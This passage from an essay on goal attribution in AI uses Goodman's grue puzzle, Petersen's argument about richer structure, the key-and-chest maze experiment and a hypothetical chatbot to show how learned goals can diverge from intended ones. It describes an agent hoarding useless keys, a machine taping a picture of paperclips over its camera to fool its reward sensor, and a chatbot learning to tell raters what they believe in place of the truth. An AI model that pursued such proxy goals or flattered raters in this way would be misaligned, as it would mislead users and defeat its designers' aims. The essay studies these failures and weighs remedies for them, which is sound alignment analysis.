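The differences between the accounts matter when the planner changes. With more willpower, the woman in the fourth account would go running, while the one in the first would stay in bed. The differences also matter if an AI system has to learn what people want by observing them. They don't matter for predicting a network whose weights and situation we know, because all the accounts predict the same actions.

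### What internal structure can settle

The theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour, so facts about how a system produces its behaviour might narrow the choice. Suppose a network stores a value for each outcome and compares these values before it acts. If researchers change a stored value and the network then chooses differently, we can reject the account that it follows the same routine whatever its goals are.

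Other differences may only be a matter of labels. If a hidden unit applies the tanh function, reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights (and of any constant added to its input) leaves the network's output unchanged. A quantity that worked like a reward then looks like a penalty. Maximizing R and minimizing −R could therefore describe the same mechanism, and researchers would have to see how the network uses the quantity to know which description is more natural.

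Petersen argues that the richer a system's structure, the fewer plausible accounts there are of what it is aiming at. Fodor's frog could be aiming at flies or at black dots, but if it also needs a warm target, "dots" no longer explains its behaviour. If it also has acute smell, sharper eyes and a memory for things that turned out to be inedible, even fewer descriptions fit. Petersen takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks there may be no single correct answer about what the simple frog is aiming at.

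Petersen applies the same idea to goals. A machine that gets its reward from images of paperclips could tape a picture of paperclips over its camera. If the reward also depends on the feel of the wire and the sound of clips landing on the pile, the machine's goal is more plausibly to make paperclips.

This is promising, but it may reveal more than one goal. In the coin agent, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall while the policy kept moving right, and someone would still have to decide which counts as the agent's goal. Petersen's method also makes a goal more definite but doesn't ensure that it is the intended one. He notes that evolution combined many rewards in people, whose goals can still defeat evolution's.

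### Keys and chests

A goal can be fully projectible and still be wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by touching it and used up one key to open each chest. It earned reward only for opening chests.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

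The researchers describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests. They suggest that the agent learned this goal partly because it comes across keys more often than it gets to open chests, which makes collecting keys easier to learn.

The goal of collecting keys is nothing like grue. "Key" is a familiar word with a long history of use in predictions, and all the keys in the game look alike. The prediction "the next key will be useful" was also well supported, since every key in training could open a chest. It failed in the test mazes once the agent held as many keys as there were chests left to open. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would then have had a reason to stop, but an agent whose goal was the keys themselves had none. A criterion that excludes grue-like predicates therefore does not solve the designers' problem, because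 it allows both the goal they intended and the one the agent learned.

### Approval as a rival to the intended goal

Many AI systems learn from people who rate their answers. "Give answers that the rater approves of" is another ordinary goal, since people predict one another's approval all the time, but the designers want answers that are honest and helpful.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* examines this case in an imaginary chatbot with a separate critic that learns to predict the ratings. To favour honesty, the critic has to compare each answer with what the system believes. To favour approval, it can compare the answer with what the system thinks the user believes. The two comparisons are about equally complex, and the system probably already makes both to predict how the user will respond, but the comparison with the user's beliefs predicts the ratings better.

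Suppose a rater judges one answer to each of 100 questions and is mistaken about five of the questions. A system that always tells the truth will get five bad ratings for correct answers, while a system that tells the rater what she already believes will get none. The evidence about emeralds before t favoured neither green nor grue, but here the evidence favours the unintended goal, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will only strengthen that evidence. Yudkowsky similarly argued in *AGI Ruin* that people's rating errors are regular enough to predict, so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors.

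A better understanding of the world doesn't remove this rival goal. If honesty were a natural latent, the system and its designers could share exactly the same concept of it, but the ratings would still reward something else. Concept extrapolation, in which the system asks its user which meaning she intended, has a related weakness, because the system might offer whichever interpretation it expects her to approve of.

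The chatbot is a deliberately simple case. Its critic starts from nothing, while current language models start from human text, which, according to the post, is probably a large part of why they are mostly nice. That starting point could make honesty the stronger feature, as Carlsmith hopes. The post predicts that its influence will fade as reinforcement learning continues, but does not measure how quickly.

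It also considers several remedies. Designers could use other AI systems to help the raters notice errors, try to keep the system from learning how its ratings are produced, or stop training the critic after it has learned good values but before it begins to value reward itself. Helping the raters notice errors would remove some of the cases in which approval and honesty conflict. If raters checked every answer carefully before judging it, telling them what they already believed would no longer earn the best ratings. But the goal "say what the raters will believe after checking" would fit the new ratings at least as well as honesty, and would differ from honesty wherever the checks fail.
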